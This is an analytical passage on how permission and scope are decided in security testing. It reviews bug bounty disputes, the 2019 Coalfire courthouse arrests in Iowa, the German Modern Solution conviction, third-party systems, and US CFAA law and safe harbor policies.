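The columns are close in value, although they look very different. CertiK returned about $2.7 million and Kraken wanted about $2.8 million, at the dollar values in Solimano's *Certik Returns $3 Million To Kraken Amid Controversy For Holding Funds ‘Hostage’*. The extra ether was worth roughly as much as the missing tether. That would fit the account in Protos' *CertiK returns funds on its own terms after hacking Kraken for $3M*, in which Taylor Monahan of the crypto wallet MetaMask noticed test accounts withdrawing tether and swapping it for ether. On June 20, Percoco confirmed that Kraken had its money back, apart from a small amount lost to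 fees.

CertiK said it began testing on June 5, but people examining the public transaction records found related activity from May 27. Some also linked the addresses involved to Tornado Cash, a service then under US sanctions that hides where cryptocurrency came from. CertiK did not answer The Block's questions about this link. It later admitted "errors in judgment" and poor communication, and said it was working with outside lawyers on its bug bounty procedures. Percoco had said Kraken was treating the matter as a criminal case. CertiK had received neither a bounty nor credit when the public argument ended.

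### Scope confirmed, then a legal letter

DJI, a Chinese drone maker, announced a bug bounty program in late August 2017 with rewards from $100 to $30,000. DJI listed the kinds of flaws it wanted reported, such as leaks of customer data, source code or encryption keys, but, according to SecurityWeek's *Drone Maker DJI, Researcher Quarrel Over Bug Bounty Program*, it didn't specify which systems researchers could test.

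Kevin Finisterre, a drone researcher, asked DJI whether its bug bounty covered its servers. On September 26, while waiting for an answer, he found keys to DJI's AWS storage in public code online. The next morning he complained that two weeks had passed without a reply and warned DJI to expect another report. That afternoon DJI answered that the program covered "all the security issues in firmware, application and servers", including privacy issues and leaks of source code. *Don’t mess with bug bounty hunters, DJI full infrastructure compromise* (sUAS News, 2017) reprints the email in long extracts from Finisterre's account.

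Finisterre wrote that he spent the next few hours examining what the keys exposed, though his message that morning suggests he had already started. The storage held customers' flight logs, passports and driver's licenses. He searched the storage for military and government addresses to judge how serious the exposure was. He sent DJI a 31-page report, and DJI offered him $30,000, the top reward.

He then waited almost a month for a contract, according to The Next Web's *Researcher informs drone maker DJI about bugs, gets called a ‘hacker’* (2017). The contract would have limited what he could say about the matter and barred him from exploiting flaws he found. Finisterre said it gave researchers no protection. Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017) reports that DJI's final offer still included no protection from legal action. While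 he negotiated with a DJI representative in the United States, the company's legal department in China sent a letter warning of possible charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Finisterre took legal advice, gave up the money and published his account in November.

DJI gave three accounts of the affair in nine days. On November 16, DJI (2017) called Finisterre a "hacker" who had refused standard terms and threatened the company. It then told The Next Web that it "did warn" him about unauthorized use of the data in a draft letter from its lawyers. On November 25, DJI (2017) denied threatening him. It said the letter was an unsigned draft and that he had negotiated for two more weeks after receiving it without complaint. DJI added that its latest terms would have let him publish after 90 days, and that he had agreed to this in principle.

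A request for ninety days of silence is not unusual, and DJI's last draft of the contract, if DJI described it accurately, was more reasonable than the version Finisterre first saw. But a letter about criminal charges is frightening, signed or not, especially to someone with an email from the same company confirming that its servers are in scope.

That email is ambiguous, however. DJI wrote that the program "covers" security issues on servers in a message that was partly about which reports it would pay for, so it could mean that researchers may test the servers, or only that DJI would reward flaws found there. DJI also didn't specify in the email how many customers' passports a researcher may open once the flaw is obvious. SecurityWeek found the security community split, with some blaming DJI for never stating the limits and others holding that Finisterre shouldn't have accessed the data.

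Staff who handled DJI's bounty program welcomed research on the servers, but the legal department later treated some of Finisterre's activities as outside the program. The staff's email and the legal department's letter were both genuine, and an outsider who saw only one of them would have decided whether DJI had consented based on which one they saw.

DJI closed off the exposed storage within a day of the report and dismissed the developers it held responsible. It published the bounty program's scope and disclosure rules after Finisterre went public. It also said it had paid almost a dozen other researchers.

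### Not rewarded or not permitted

AppSec Santa, a newsletter by a former seller of security tools, describes a dispute between the chip maker AMD and a researcher who blogs as MrBruh. The dispute was about money and publicity, though it too began with the phrase "out of scope". Nobody seems to have accused MrBruh of testing anything without permission.

MrBruh found that AMD's automatic updater for Windows downloaded programs over an unencrypted connection and didn't check that they came from AMD. Someone on the same network could therefore replace an update with malware, which the computer would run. AMD's bounty platform closed his report. The program excluded man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker intercepts and alters traffic between two computers, and the updater came with optional tools.

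After MrBruh's write-up attracted attention on Hacker News, a technology forum, AMD's security team contacted him again within a day. AMD later fixed the flaw, assigned it a public identification number and credited him, but still refused to pay, citing the same exclusion. He wanted to publish after 90 days, but AMD wanted more time. The full account appeared in June 2026, 124 days after his report.

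AMD's refusal to pay is consistent with its rules. A company can decline to pay for a class of bug and still fix one that is reported. But the exclusion was a poor guide to how serious the flaw was, and the first decision apparently left AMD with no plan to fix it until the public began reading about it.

The exclusion is also weak evidence about permission. Researchers can intercept their own PC's traffic without touching anyone else's machine, so here "man-in-the-middle attacks are out of scope" plausibly means that such reports earn no reward. In a retailer's policy, the same words might also be meant to stop researchers from intercepting customers' connections in a café. Someone deciding whether to help with the test would need to know whose traffic it intercepts.

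AppSec Santa advises researchers to read the scope as a payment contract before spending a weekend on a bug. This is sensible advice for AMD's exclusions, but it would be dangerous as a general rule. Kraken also used its bounty rules to limit conduct, and a researcher who looked only at what the program paid for would miss those limits.

### Rules that changed afterward

Companies can also withdraw a promise. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes the case of Voatz, whose mobile voting app officials used in several US elections. In 2020, MIT researchers found flaws in the app, and Voatz denied the findings. It removed legal protections for independent researchers and, according to some of those involved, reported a researcher to the FBI. HackerOne then removed Voatz from its platform.

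It is hard to tell how removing a safe harbor affects researchers who have already finished testing. They followed the rules they could see, but the company may now read the old wording less generously. Anthropic partly addresses this by applying the policy in force when a flaw is disclosed. This protects researchers who have already reported a flaw, but leaves those still writing their reports exposed to new terms.

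HackerOne's response was a serious penalty for Voatz, which wanted researchers' goodwill. But the response could not restore researchers' protection, because only Voatz could promise not to take action against them.

### Publishing the flaw

Microsoft's 2026 dispute with a researcher who uses the name Nightmare Eclipse was about disclosure and hardly about access. In May the researcher published several unpatched Windows flaws, with code to exploit them. According to the researcher, Microsoft had already received the details and had deleted the account used for reporting bugs. Microsoft said the researcher had not coordinated the release properly, accused the researcher of enabling crime, and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible law enforcement action.

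Many security researchers took this as a threat. Microsoft later clarified that it did not plan to act against people for doing or publishing security research, but might still cooperate with the authorities over crimes that hurt its customers. Simpson, an attorney and former federal prosecutor, thinks Microsoft should have made that distinction from the start, and that talk of prosecution discourages people from reporting flaws.

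Microsoft had reason to worry, because working exploit code for an unfixed flaw helps attackers immediately, while ordinary users can do little until a fix arrives. But the harm came from publishing, and a list of systems people may test would not have settled when the researcher could publish. The clarification doesn't fully settle it either. If criminals use published code against Microsoft's customers, the company could describe the author as a researcher or as someone who contributed to the harm.

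Timing was also a problem in the DJI and AMD disputes, where both sides accepted that the flaw was real but couldn't agree on how long to keep it secret. AppSec Santa suggests agreeing on a disclosure date before handing over the details. A researcher has more leverage before sharing them, but a company could easily mistake the request for a threat. Under Kraken's current policy, withholding details until the company meets other demands counts as a ransom demand.

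### What the archive of legal threats shows

Microsoft's statement about Nightmare Eclipse is the newest entry in *Research Threats*, an archive of legal threats against security researchers. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for safe harbors, maintains the archive. The July 6, 2026 version lists 75 confirmed incidents, going back to a fight over DVD encryption in 2000.

The threats varied. Many came in lawyers' letters, and some senders later dropped them. A British court stopped a researcher from publishing flaws in Volkswagen's cars, and the paper came out two years later. The city of Columbus, Ohio, sued a man who had told reporters what criminals had stolen from it. Four students reported flaws in FreeHour, a timetable app, and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. Police then searched the homes of three of them. A German court fined a programmer €3,000 in the Modern Solution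 case. Chase Bank canceled a researcher's credit card after he showed the bank how to create unlimited reward points.

Very few of the archive's 75 entries concern bounty scope. Judging by their descriptions, only two involve participants in a bounty program, Apple's in both cases. Denis Tokarev complained that Apple had neither paid nor credited him for flaws in the iPhone's software, and Apple later had his copy of some internal documentation taken down. Corellium, which sells a research platform, fought a copyright suit from Apple and said Apple owed it $300,000 in bounties. Corellium's case touches on what Apple's rules allowed researchers to do with its software, but neither entry is about someone who accessed an excluded system. Another entry, on the arrest of two Coalfire testers in Iowa, concerns the scope of a contracted test.

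So the archive gives a count of three at most, and it is too incomplete to show that 4% of legal threats arise from scope. It has no entry for Wineberg, Finisterre, CertiK or Voatz, although lawyers or the police came up in all four disputes. Its maintainers depend on readers to tell them what is missing. It also has no entries between July 2024 and May 2026, which could mean that companies made no legal threats in that period or that nobody added any.

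The entries also vary in kind. Two cover the Missouri governor's accusations against a newspaper that found teachers' data exposed on a state website, one for the paper and one for its reporter. The archive also includes a trademark argument over domain names and a lawsuit against a journalist. Its maintainers list five cases separately because they think the researcher "crossed the line". Hari Prasad appears both in that list and among the 75 for his work on Indian voting machines.

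The main obstacle to calculating a rate is that nobody knows how many tests or reports passed without trouble. The number must be large, since Stamos said in 2015 that Facebook handled hundreds of reports a day, and Kraken counts 434 in the past year for its own program. The archive also can't include threats that ended in a confidential settlement, or research that people abandoned out of fear. In a US government survey that Simpson cites, 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company on disclosure. The archive is good evidence that reporting a flaw can go badly wrong for the person who reports it, but it can't be used to work out how often that happens.

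### How scope failed to settle the disputes

Some rules set a general standard where the tester needed a specific limit. People who disagree about what a test is meant to prove will also disagree about what "only what is needed" allows, and "good faith effort to avoid privacy violations" doesn't specify what a researcher should do with a company's own keys. DJI had hardly any written rules, and its staff and lawyers gave different answers. AMD applied its rule quite literally, but the rule was about payment, and the argument moved on to the repair and the publication date. Voatz changed its promises to researchers. The Nightmare Eclipse dispute was about something that a list of permitted systems doesn't cover.

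Better drafting would have helped in different ways.

| Dispute | What scope left unsettled | What might have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Wineberg and Facebook | Whether he could use keys he found | A rule on found credentials, or an answer to his question |
| CertiK and Kraken | How large a withdrawal was needed as proof | A cash limit, with prior consent for any test of the alarms |
| Finisterre and DJI | How much customer data he could open, and who could approve it | Published terms that DJI's lawyers had already accepted |
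| MrBruh and AMD | Whether AMD would fix an unpaid flaw, and when he could publish | Separate rules for payment, repair and publication |
| Researchers and Voatz | Whether legal protection would last | A promise that later changes would not affect earlier research |
| Nightmare Eclipse and Microsoft | When the researcher could publish exploit code | A publication date that both sides had agreed |

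No policy can list everything a tester might do, so some companies add a rule for actions their policy doesn't mention. Kraken now requires researchers to notify it before they take any such action. This puts the burden on the researcher who wants to go further, which seems right when the next step could move millions of dollars. But the rule works only if the company replies. Wineberg did ask, and Finisterre waited two weeks for an answer that DJI's lawyers later failed to honor.

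Anyone helping these testers at the time would have had trouble foreseeing the problem. A helper could have read Facebook's public promise, but Wineberg's unanswered question was private. DJI's confirmation was in a private email, and no one had yet objected to it. A helper who asked CertiK's staff whether they were doing security research would have heard yes, whether the amount involved was $4 or $3 million.

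## What if the person who gave permission did not control the target?

DJI's staff and lawyers disagreed about what a researcher could do, but nobody doubted that DJI could let people test its own storage. Sometimes a client clearly permits a test of something that belongs, at least partly, to someone else. This happened in 2019 to two employees of Coalfire, a US security firm, at a courthouse in Iowa. They had a signed contract and a client who answered the phone, but the building's owner had never agreed to the test.

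### What the Iowa courts agreed to

Iowa's state court administration first hired Coalfire in 2015, for tests that included physical break-ins, and hired the firm again in 2019 for $75,000. According to the Fairmont Sentinel's *Iowa* (2019), the administration's head of information technology signed the 2019 contract. The contract covered buildings as well as computers, and Coalfire planned to try to collect paper documents at the sites it entered.

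The fullest account of the case is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), a court filing written from the testers' side but with detailed citations to the contract documents and police video. The rules of engagement named Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn as the testers and gave them from September 8 to September 13 to test sites that included the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. The courts did not want local police or security staff to know about the test in advance. Three court administration employees signed the testers' authorization letter.

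Mark Rasch, a lawyer who created the US Justice Department's computer crime unit, read the rules of engagement after the courts released them. In Security Current, he called them "pretty comprehensive". The rules allowed the testers to follow staff through doors, pick locks and install devices such as wireless routers. Two floors of one courthouse were out of scope, except to show that the testers could get in.

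The documents were less clear about when and how the testers could enter. The table compares the conflicting terms with what the two men did. It draws on the filing, the extracts in SecureWorld (2019), and Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020).

| Subject | Permission | Restriction | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Physical tests "can be during the day and evening" | Testing from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time | Entered around midnight |
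| Doors | Lock-picking and "limited physical bypass" | No forcing doors open | Worked the latch with a plastic cutting board |
| Alarms | Physical attacks on the building | No "alarm subversion" | Set off the alarm and waited for the police |

Iowa is an hour ahead of Mountain time, so the daytime limit there was 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., the hours Raccoon Valley Radio reported. One paragraph of the testers' own filing gives the permitted hours as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., but a later one cites the daytime limit. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two men say the courts had asked them to focus on covert entry after hours. That request would explain the timing, but it should have been in the rules without a contradictory clause nearby.

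The testers have the better argument about the door and the alarm. They moved the latch with a piece of plastic, which did no damage and is closer to picking a lock than to forcing a door. The alarm went off, and subverting an alarm most naturally means preventing that.

### The arrest

The testers had already used the authorization letter successfully once that week. They got into the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines, part of the State Capitol complex, where a state trooper found them, checked their authorization and let them continue. The testers left a business card on an employee's desk, and he emailed his congratulations in the morning.

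When the testers reached the Dallas County Courthouse on the night of September 10, they found a door unlocked. They closed it, let it lock and opened it again with the cutting board, so they could test the building as if someone had secured it properly. The first police officer arrived at 12:31 a.m. About ten minutes later, the testers came down the stairs with their hands raised and handed over their driver's licenses and the letter.

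A sergeant phoned Andrew Shirley, one of the letter's signatories, who said that the men were working for the courts and that the letter covered the situation. DeMercurio and Wynn also offered to show the deputies the full contract on a laptop, but nobody accepted. At 12:54 a deputy told the two men they could leave, but they stayed to talk.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later and told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the court. DeMercurio replied, "This is the address they gave us." Leonard talked with them for less than 45 seconds before turning to an officer about taking them in. Deputies arrested both men at 1:04.

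By then the officers had done the checks that an authorization letter makes possible. They knew who the testers were, and they had phoned a signatory, who confirmed that the test included this courthouse. The call showed that the letter was genuine, but it couldn't show that the state court administration had the right to let people break into the building, because the signatory worked for that administration. Later that night, Shirley argued to Leonard that the courts had offices there, which is a reason for the courts to have some say but doesn't settle how much.

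Leonard later gave other reasons for the arrest. He considered using the cutting board to be forcing a door open, CyberScoop reports. He also cited the daytime hours, and years later he testified that he hadn't believed Shirley. According to the testers' filing, his only objection on video was that the state had no authority over the building, and the sergeant agreed under questioning that this was the essence of the sheriff's argument that night.

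Letters like this one usually get testers released. McAndrew (2019), in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*, wrote that Coalfire had done hundreds of such tests and that this was the first time a letter and a call from the client had failed to get its people released at once. Most clients presumably control the buildings they ask Coalfire to enter, so a genuine letter normally gives valid permission too.

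### Who could permit a break-in at the courthouse?

The county based its claim on ownership. When lawmakers took up the matter, the Associated Press (2019) explained that Iowa's counties own and protect their courthouses and provide space in them to the state-run courts. McAndrew quotes an email in which Leonard wrote that the building belonged to the county's taxpayers and that the state "had no authority to authorize a break-in". Amy Sinclair, who chaired the state senate's oversight committee, largely agreed.

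The testers make a reasonable case in their filing that the county and the courts shared control of the courthouse. Leonard conceded that the county had to give the courts space, and called them a "rent-free tenant". A judge chaired the courthouse security committee, and in 2008 another judge issued a security order for the building that the sheriff had to carry out. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court banned weapons from county courthouses, including their public areas, citing its constitutional power to supervise the lower courts.

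These facts show that judges could set some security rules for the whole building, but the power to ban guns from the hallways doesn't obviously include the power to send testers in at midnight. The 2017 order was also a public act of the state's highest court, while the testers relied on a confidential contract signed by an IT manager. The building also housed county offices, whose staff had no part in that contract.

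State court officials hired a law firm, Faegre Baker Daniels, to investigate. Its October 2019 report, summarized by the Associated Press (2019), found that the contract was ambiguous and that the courts had supervised the work poorly. It found no deception or ill intent by Coalfire or the court administration. The investigators thought the greatest problem was that neither the administration nor Coalfire had considered the effect on counties. They thought the courts could probably manage security in the areas the courts oversaw, but it was unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, so the testers lacked clear permission for the outside door and the stairs. The investigators had no information from law enforcement because the county attorney's office gave them none.

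The court administration did little to defend the permission it had given. It first said that it "did not intend, or anticipate" that the work would include forced entry into a building, and it apologized to the county. A week after the arrests, it said that it and Coalfire had "different interpretations of the scope", in a statement reprinted in Security Boulevard's *The Beans, Shall We Say, Have Been Spilt* (2019). Given the lock-picking clause, the first statement is hard to believe unless the people who approved the contract hadn't read it closely. As at DJI, an employee who knew about the work confirmed it, and the organization then took a different position.

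### How the charges and the lawsuit ended

DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possession of burglary tools. A magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said nobody had told her the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known.

On October 29 the county attorney reduced the charges to trespass, and on January 30, 2020 he dropped them. In a joint statement with Coalfire, published in TrustedSec's *A Message of Support*, he said that continued prosecution would not best serve "the long-term interests of justice". By then, the Iowa Supreme Court had banned security testers from physically breaking into courthouses or entering them after hours. It also required that a lawyer review every testing contract and that court administrators consult local officials.

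The testers sued Dallas County and Leonard. On January 21, 2026, they agreed to drop the suit in return for $600,000 from the county, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, a statement by their lawyer (Diaz, 2026). Diaz called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's courts, and complained that legal immunity had protected the courts from a claim. De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, but neither the prosecution nor the lawsuit ended in a verdict on whether the courts could permit a break-in at the county's building.

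To show authority over the courthouse, the testers would have needed a signature from someone who could speak for Dallas County, or a written agreement between the county and the courts about who may order tests of which areas. Warning the sheriff would have spoiled the test, because the courts wanted to see how local law enforcement would respond. The county could have avoided this by letting one official outside the sheriff's office approve the test in confidence, much as European banks limit knowledge of their tests to a small control team. The courts could also have restricted the test to rooms they clearly controlled, though this would have excluded the front door.

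Coalfire could also have checked who owned the building, as PTES has testers do for internet addresses. By searching the property records, it would probably have noticed the question of ownership before the sheriff raised it.

### Modern Solution

In the Modern Solution case, a customer asked a freelance programmer to fix a fault, and the work led him to access a computer that belonged to the customer's supplier. The courts' judgments are known mainly through heise online, a German technology news site. Scherschel's *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*, published there, covers the whole case.

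Modern Solution sold software that connected small online shops to large marketplaces such as Otto and Kaufland. In June 2021 one of its customers had a database problem and asked the programmer to look into it. He noticed that the software on the customer's machine connected to a database on Modern Solution's own servers. The database password was stored unencrypted in the program file and was the same for every customer. He said he found it by opening the file in an ordinary text editor. When he used the password to look at the database, he could see the personal data of about 700,000 shoppers from all the shops that used the software.

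He took screenshots and reported the flaw. After Modern Solution fixed it, he made it public with the help of an e-commerce blogger. The company reported him to the police, who searched his home and took his work equipment. According to *Research Threats*, the company had called him an "ethical hacker" in its breach notice. Scherschel writes in a second article on the case that the company claimed to the police that he wanted to harm it because he was working on competing software.

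| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Jülich District Court | Refused to try the case because the data lacked effective protection |
| July 2023 | Aachen Regional Court | Ordered a trial, since a password was protection enough |
| January 2024 | Jülich District Court | Convicted the programmer and fined him €3,000 |
| November 2024 | Aachen Regional Court | Dismissed his appeal |
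| July 2025 | Cologne Higher Regional Court | Found no legal error, which made the conviction binding |
| September 2025 | Federal Constitutional Court | Declined to hear his complaint, without giving reasons |

The last decision is final. The programmer's lawyers had hoped that even a rejection would include some guidance on the German hacking law, but it included none.

His defense was that Modern Solution had supplied the software, with everything in it, to his customer, so he had only looked at data intended for him. The argument has some merit. The customer's copy of the program routinely used that password to log in to the database, which also held the customer's own orders, and a shop can surely ask its technician to look at its own orders.

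The customer could let the programmer examine its own computer, but it had no evident right to let him browse Modern Solution's server. The database there also held every other shop's orders, and one shop can't give permission on behalf of the others or the company that runs the server.

The courts instead based the conviction on the password. The Jülich judge held that connecting to the database was an offense because a password protected it, even though the company had given that password to its customers. The Aachen court also put some weight on what he did next, saying he could have avoided liability by disconnecting once he realized he was seeing customer data he shouldn't see. Scherschel reports in *Modern Solution* that trial observers told heise online the screenshots were crucial to the appeal, because they proved both that he had accessed the data and that he should have known better.

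The two courts' reasoning is hard to reconcile. If connecting was already a crime, disconnecting quickly shouldn't have saved him. To stay out of legal trouble, a technician would have to follow the stricter view and never use the password. Many programmers would find that absurd when the password came with their client's software.

No document in this case was forged or misleading, and nobody seems to have doubted that the customer had hired him. The missing evidence was a message from Modern Solution allowing him to inspect its database, or a term in the customer's contract giving the customer's contractors that right. A published vulnerability disclosure policy might also have helped, if it covered the server and let researchers look for flaws there.

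### Ordinary third-party assets

Most testers will never break into a courthouse, but they routinely encounter systems that more than one party controls. Harbour Shop, the invented retailer, could face this problem in several ways.

One example is shared hosting, where a hosting company puts many customers' websites on one machine. Suppose the shop's blog shares a server with a dentist's website and a football club's. The shop can permit a test of its own pages and files. But if the tester scans the whole server, or lists its folders to prove a flaw, the test also affects the dentist, the club and the host. The tester needs the host's consent for anything beyond the shop's account, unless the host has already published rules that allow it.

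Outside software services are easier to overlook because the address appears to belong to the company that gave permission. The domain records for `pay.harbourshop.example` can send visitors to servers that a payment company runs. Harbour Shop could pass a technical check proving that it controls the name, but the check wouldn't show who controls the servers. The tester needs permission from the payment company, through either its own policy or written consent.

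GitHub cannot authorize research on another company's behalf, and in its safe harbor it warns researchers that the other company may still sue them or go to the police. It tells them to consult that company's bounty policy, or to contact the company before testing. If a researcher's report affects another company, GitHub will share details that don't identify the researcher, but only after the company commits in writing not to take legal action over the report. It won't share the researcher's name without the researcher's written permission.

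GitHub also promises that if a third party takes legal action, it will make it known that the researcher followed GitHub's rules. It doesn't promise to defend the researcher or pay the costs. Such a statement could help show good faith, but like Shirley's assurances to the sheriff, it would be a truthful account of what one organization had allowed, given to someone who disputes that organization's right to allow it.

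A company that announces an acquisition may not control the other company's systems. If Harbour Shop announces that it is buying a bookseller, the sale may not have closed, or the seller may still be running the servers during a handover. Some buyers take only the brand and the customer list. A press release is therefore poor evidence that the bookseller's website now comes under Harbour Shop's bounty program. A researcher would need a statement, made after the sale closed, that names the systems and comes from the company now running them.

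A company's forgotten subdomain can point to a computer that someone else controls. Suppose Harbour Shop ran a summer competition at `summer.harbourshop.example` on a rented server, then canceled the server without deleting the domain record. The hosting company may assign the same internet address to a new customer. The subdomain still matches the wildcard in the shop's policy, so a researcher who follows the policy could end up attacking an unrelated business. Before going further than the kind of subdomain takeover that Intigriti pays for, the researcher should ask whether the shop still has an account for whatever the record points to.

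Companies register domains for fixed periods, and if a client's registration lapses, the client loses control of the name itself and somebody else can buy it. An old scope list may still include the domain, and the permission may have been valid when the client signed, so the tester should check the registration again just before the test. The new owner can also receive email sent to addresses at the old domain, so a tester who writes to the contact in an old authorization letter may get confirmation from someone with no connection to the client.

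## When does the law treat a test as authorized?

The Iowa testers and the German programmer faced criminal charges because someone disputed their permission. Each country decides whose permission counts and how to treat a tester who lacks it. The US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which DJI's lawyers cited to Finisterre. It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" but doesn't define authorization, so courts and prosecutors have had to interpret the word.

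### Access without permission and access beyond it

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It applies to practically any computer connected to the internet. A stranger who breaks through Harbour Shop's staff login has no authorization. A customer who logs in properly and then uses a flaw to read another customer's order exceeds the access the shop authorized.

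For years, appeals courts disagreed about whether people violated the CFAA by using valid access for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court took up the question in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money in a database his department allowed him to use only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the two sides disagreed about the word "so". Under the CFAA, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took this to mean not entitled to obtain in those circumstances, so violating any restriction on purpose could have been a crime. By six votes to three, the justices took it to mean not entitled to obtain by using the computer. Van Buren was allowed to look up license plates on the computer, so his motive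 didn't make it a crime under this provision.

The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either may enter a given part of a system or may not. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared computers to land, where someone invited in for one purpose trespasses by using the visit for another.

On the majority's reading, a penetration tester with permission to open a client's customer database wouldn't exceed authorized access by copying the data to sell it, though fraud or trade secret laws might apply. But a well-meaning tester who opened a database on the exclude list might violate the CFAA.

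In a footnote, the justices left open whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. The Congressional Research Service sets out three possible readings. Written rules might count if they put some information off limits entirely, rather than limiting what people may do with it. Courts might use a mainly technical test but also consider written rules, so that a password counts for less if its owner hands it out and lets people use it. Or the footnote might just preserve earlier rulings that a company can end someone's permission by sending a letter telling them to stop.

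A bounty policy consists mostly of written limits. Harbour Shop's policy bans testing of its payment site. A researcher who breaks through that site's login bypasses a technical barrier and violates the written ban. If the researcher only reads pages there that anyone can open, only the written ban applies, and its force under the CFAA is uncertain. The limit of five requests a second restricts how people test without closing off any part of the system, so breaking it probably doesn't by itself exceed authorized access. But the CFAA also punishes people who intentionally damage a computer, and a tester who deliberately knocked the shop offline could violate that rule.

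The second reading would have given the programmer in the Modern Solution case an argument, because the company gave every customer its database password.

### What federal prosecutors have agreed not to charge

In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a charging policy narrower than the CFAA might allow. Under the policy, set out in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of the department's manual for prosecutors, prosecutors may charge someone with access without authorization only if nobody with the power to give permission had given it under any circumstances, the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and a prosecution would serve the department's goals. The knowledge requirement should help a tester who believed a client's false claim to own a server.

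To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must show that code or configuration divided the computer into areas, and that the defendant entered an area that was always off limits to them. They may not bring a case only because someone broke a public website's terms of service, for example by embellishing a dating profile. They also may not argue that permission ended automatically when the user broke a condition. If the owner clearly demands that the person stop, and the person receives and understands the demand, the department treats permission as over from then on.

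The department is a little inconsistent about written limits. Its main rule requires a division made by code "rather than through contracts", but its commentary makes an exception for a contract or policy that completely bans someone from particular files or accounts. An exclude list in a penetration testing contract looks a lot like such a ban, so a tester would be unwise to rely on the main rule and ignore the list.

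The department also tells prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. Its definition of such research comes from a 2021 recommendation by the head of the US Copyright Office and has three conditions. Two of them, which cover the purpose of the research and avoiding harm, are also in HackerOne's safe harbor. The third is that the person uses what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

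Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify as good-faith security research. Van Buren's motive didn't affect whether he had broken the law, but a tester's motive can determine whether the government prosecutes.

This definition doesn't require the owner's consent. A researcher who tested a company's website without permission could meet all three conditions by working carefully and reporting the flaw. The department would then decline to prosecute, but that wouldn't make the access authorized. Asking a tester only whether the work is in good faith therefore doesn't establish whether the owner agreed to it.

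In May 2026 the manual still had this text, marked as last updated in May 2022. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it said the policy was the first to direct prosecutors not to charge good-faith research. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* says it is unclear how much the department's practice would change.

The policy is guidance for federal prosecutors, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. It doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher under the CFAA. State prosecutors enforce state laws and make their own decisions, and the burglary charges in Iowa were state charges.

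### What a safe harbor clause promises

An owner can offer some of the protection that the federal policy can't. Companies that adopt HackerOne's standard safe harbor text agree to consider good-faith research authorized. They commit not to sue or report the researcher, including for getting around technical protections on applications in scope. They also waive any part of their terms of service that conflicts with the research, and if someone else takes legal action, they commit to take steps to make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

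A company's promise not to sue binds only that company. Police and prosecutors can still act, and so can other companies whose systems the test touches. A company's public statement that it considers the research authorized may protect the researcher more widely, because under the CFAA the prosecution has to prove that the researcher lacked authorization. That would be awkward to prove when the system's owner had published its agreement in advance.

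That argument is strong but untested in the appeal courts, where a ruling would matter most. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, expressly declined to decide whether a bounty program can authorize qualified researchers to access protected computers. The case before it did not require an answer. Under their own policy, federal prosecutors would have trouble bringing a case if someone with authority over the system had agreed to the access, but appeal courts do not have to follow that policy.

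HackerOne's short statement, which companies adopt, applies while the program is active, to researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its guidelines. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers and researchers, adds that a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively or decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. Both principles are sensible, but neither is in the statement, so a researcher who relied on them in court would have to argue that the guide helps to explain it.

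HackerOne turns this safe harbor on by default for new programs. Adopting it doesn't add systems to a program's scope, and HackerOne requires customers who request a test of someone else's system to have the right to authorize the test. IBM (2025) uses a similar definition of good-faith research but requires researchers to avoid harming IBM as well as individuals and the public. A researcher who embarrassed the company or interrupted its business might meet HackerOne's definition but find IBM's harder to meet.

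Microsoft ties its protection more closely to its rules. Its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, as updated on November 20, 2026, require researchers to obey the law. For that requirement, Microsoft considers research authorized if it is in good faith and follows the program's terms and rules of engagement. Those rules forbid "unauthorized access to data or systems", denial-of-service testing, social engineering and any activity after a successful exploit. This is slightly circular, since research is authorized if it follows the rules, and the rules forbid unauthorized access. In practice, researchers have to use the more specific bans to find the limit.

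Microsoft can change its terms at any time, and anyone who participates after a change accepts the new version. The terms also limit a researcher's recovery for any breach to $100 in direct damages. If Microsoft broke its promise and sued a researcher, the researcher could still raise the promise as a defense, but could apparently recover little money from Microsoft.

### Safe harbors for AI research

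AI companies were slow to make such promises about their own models. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. HackerOne launched a second standard text for this purpose on January 20, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026).

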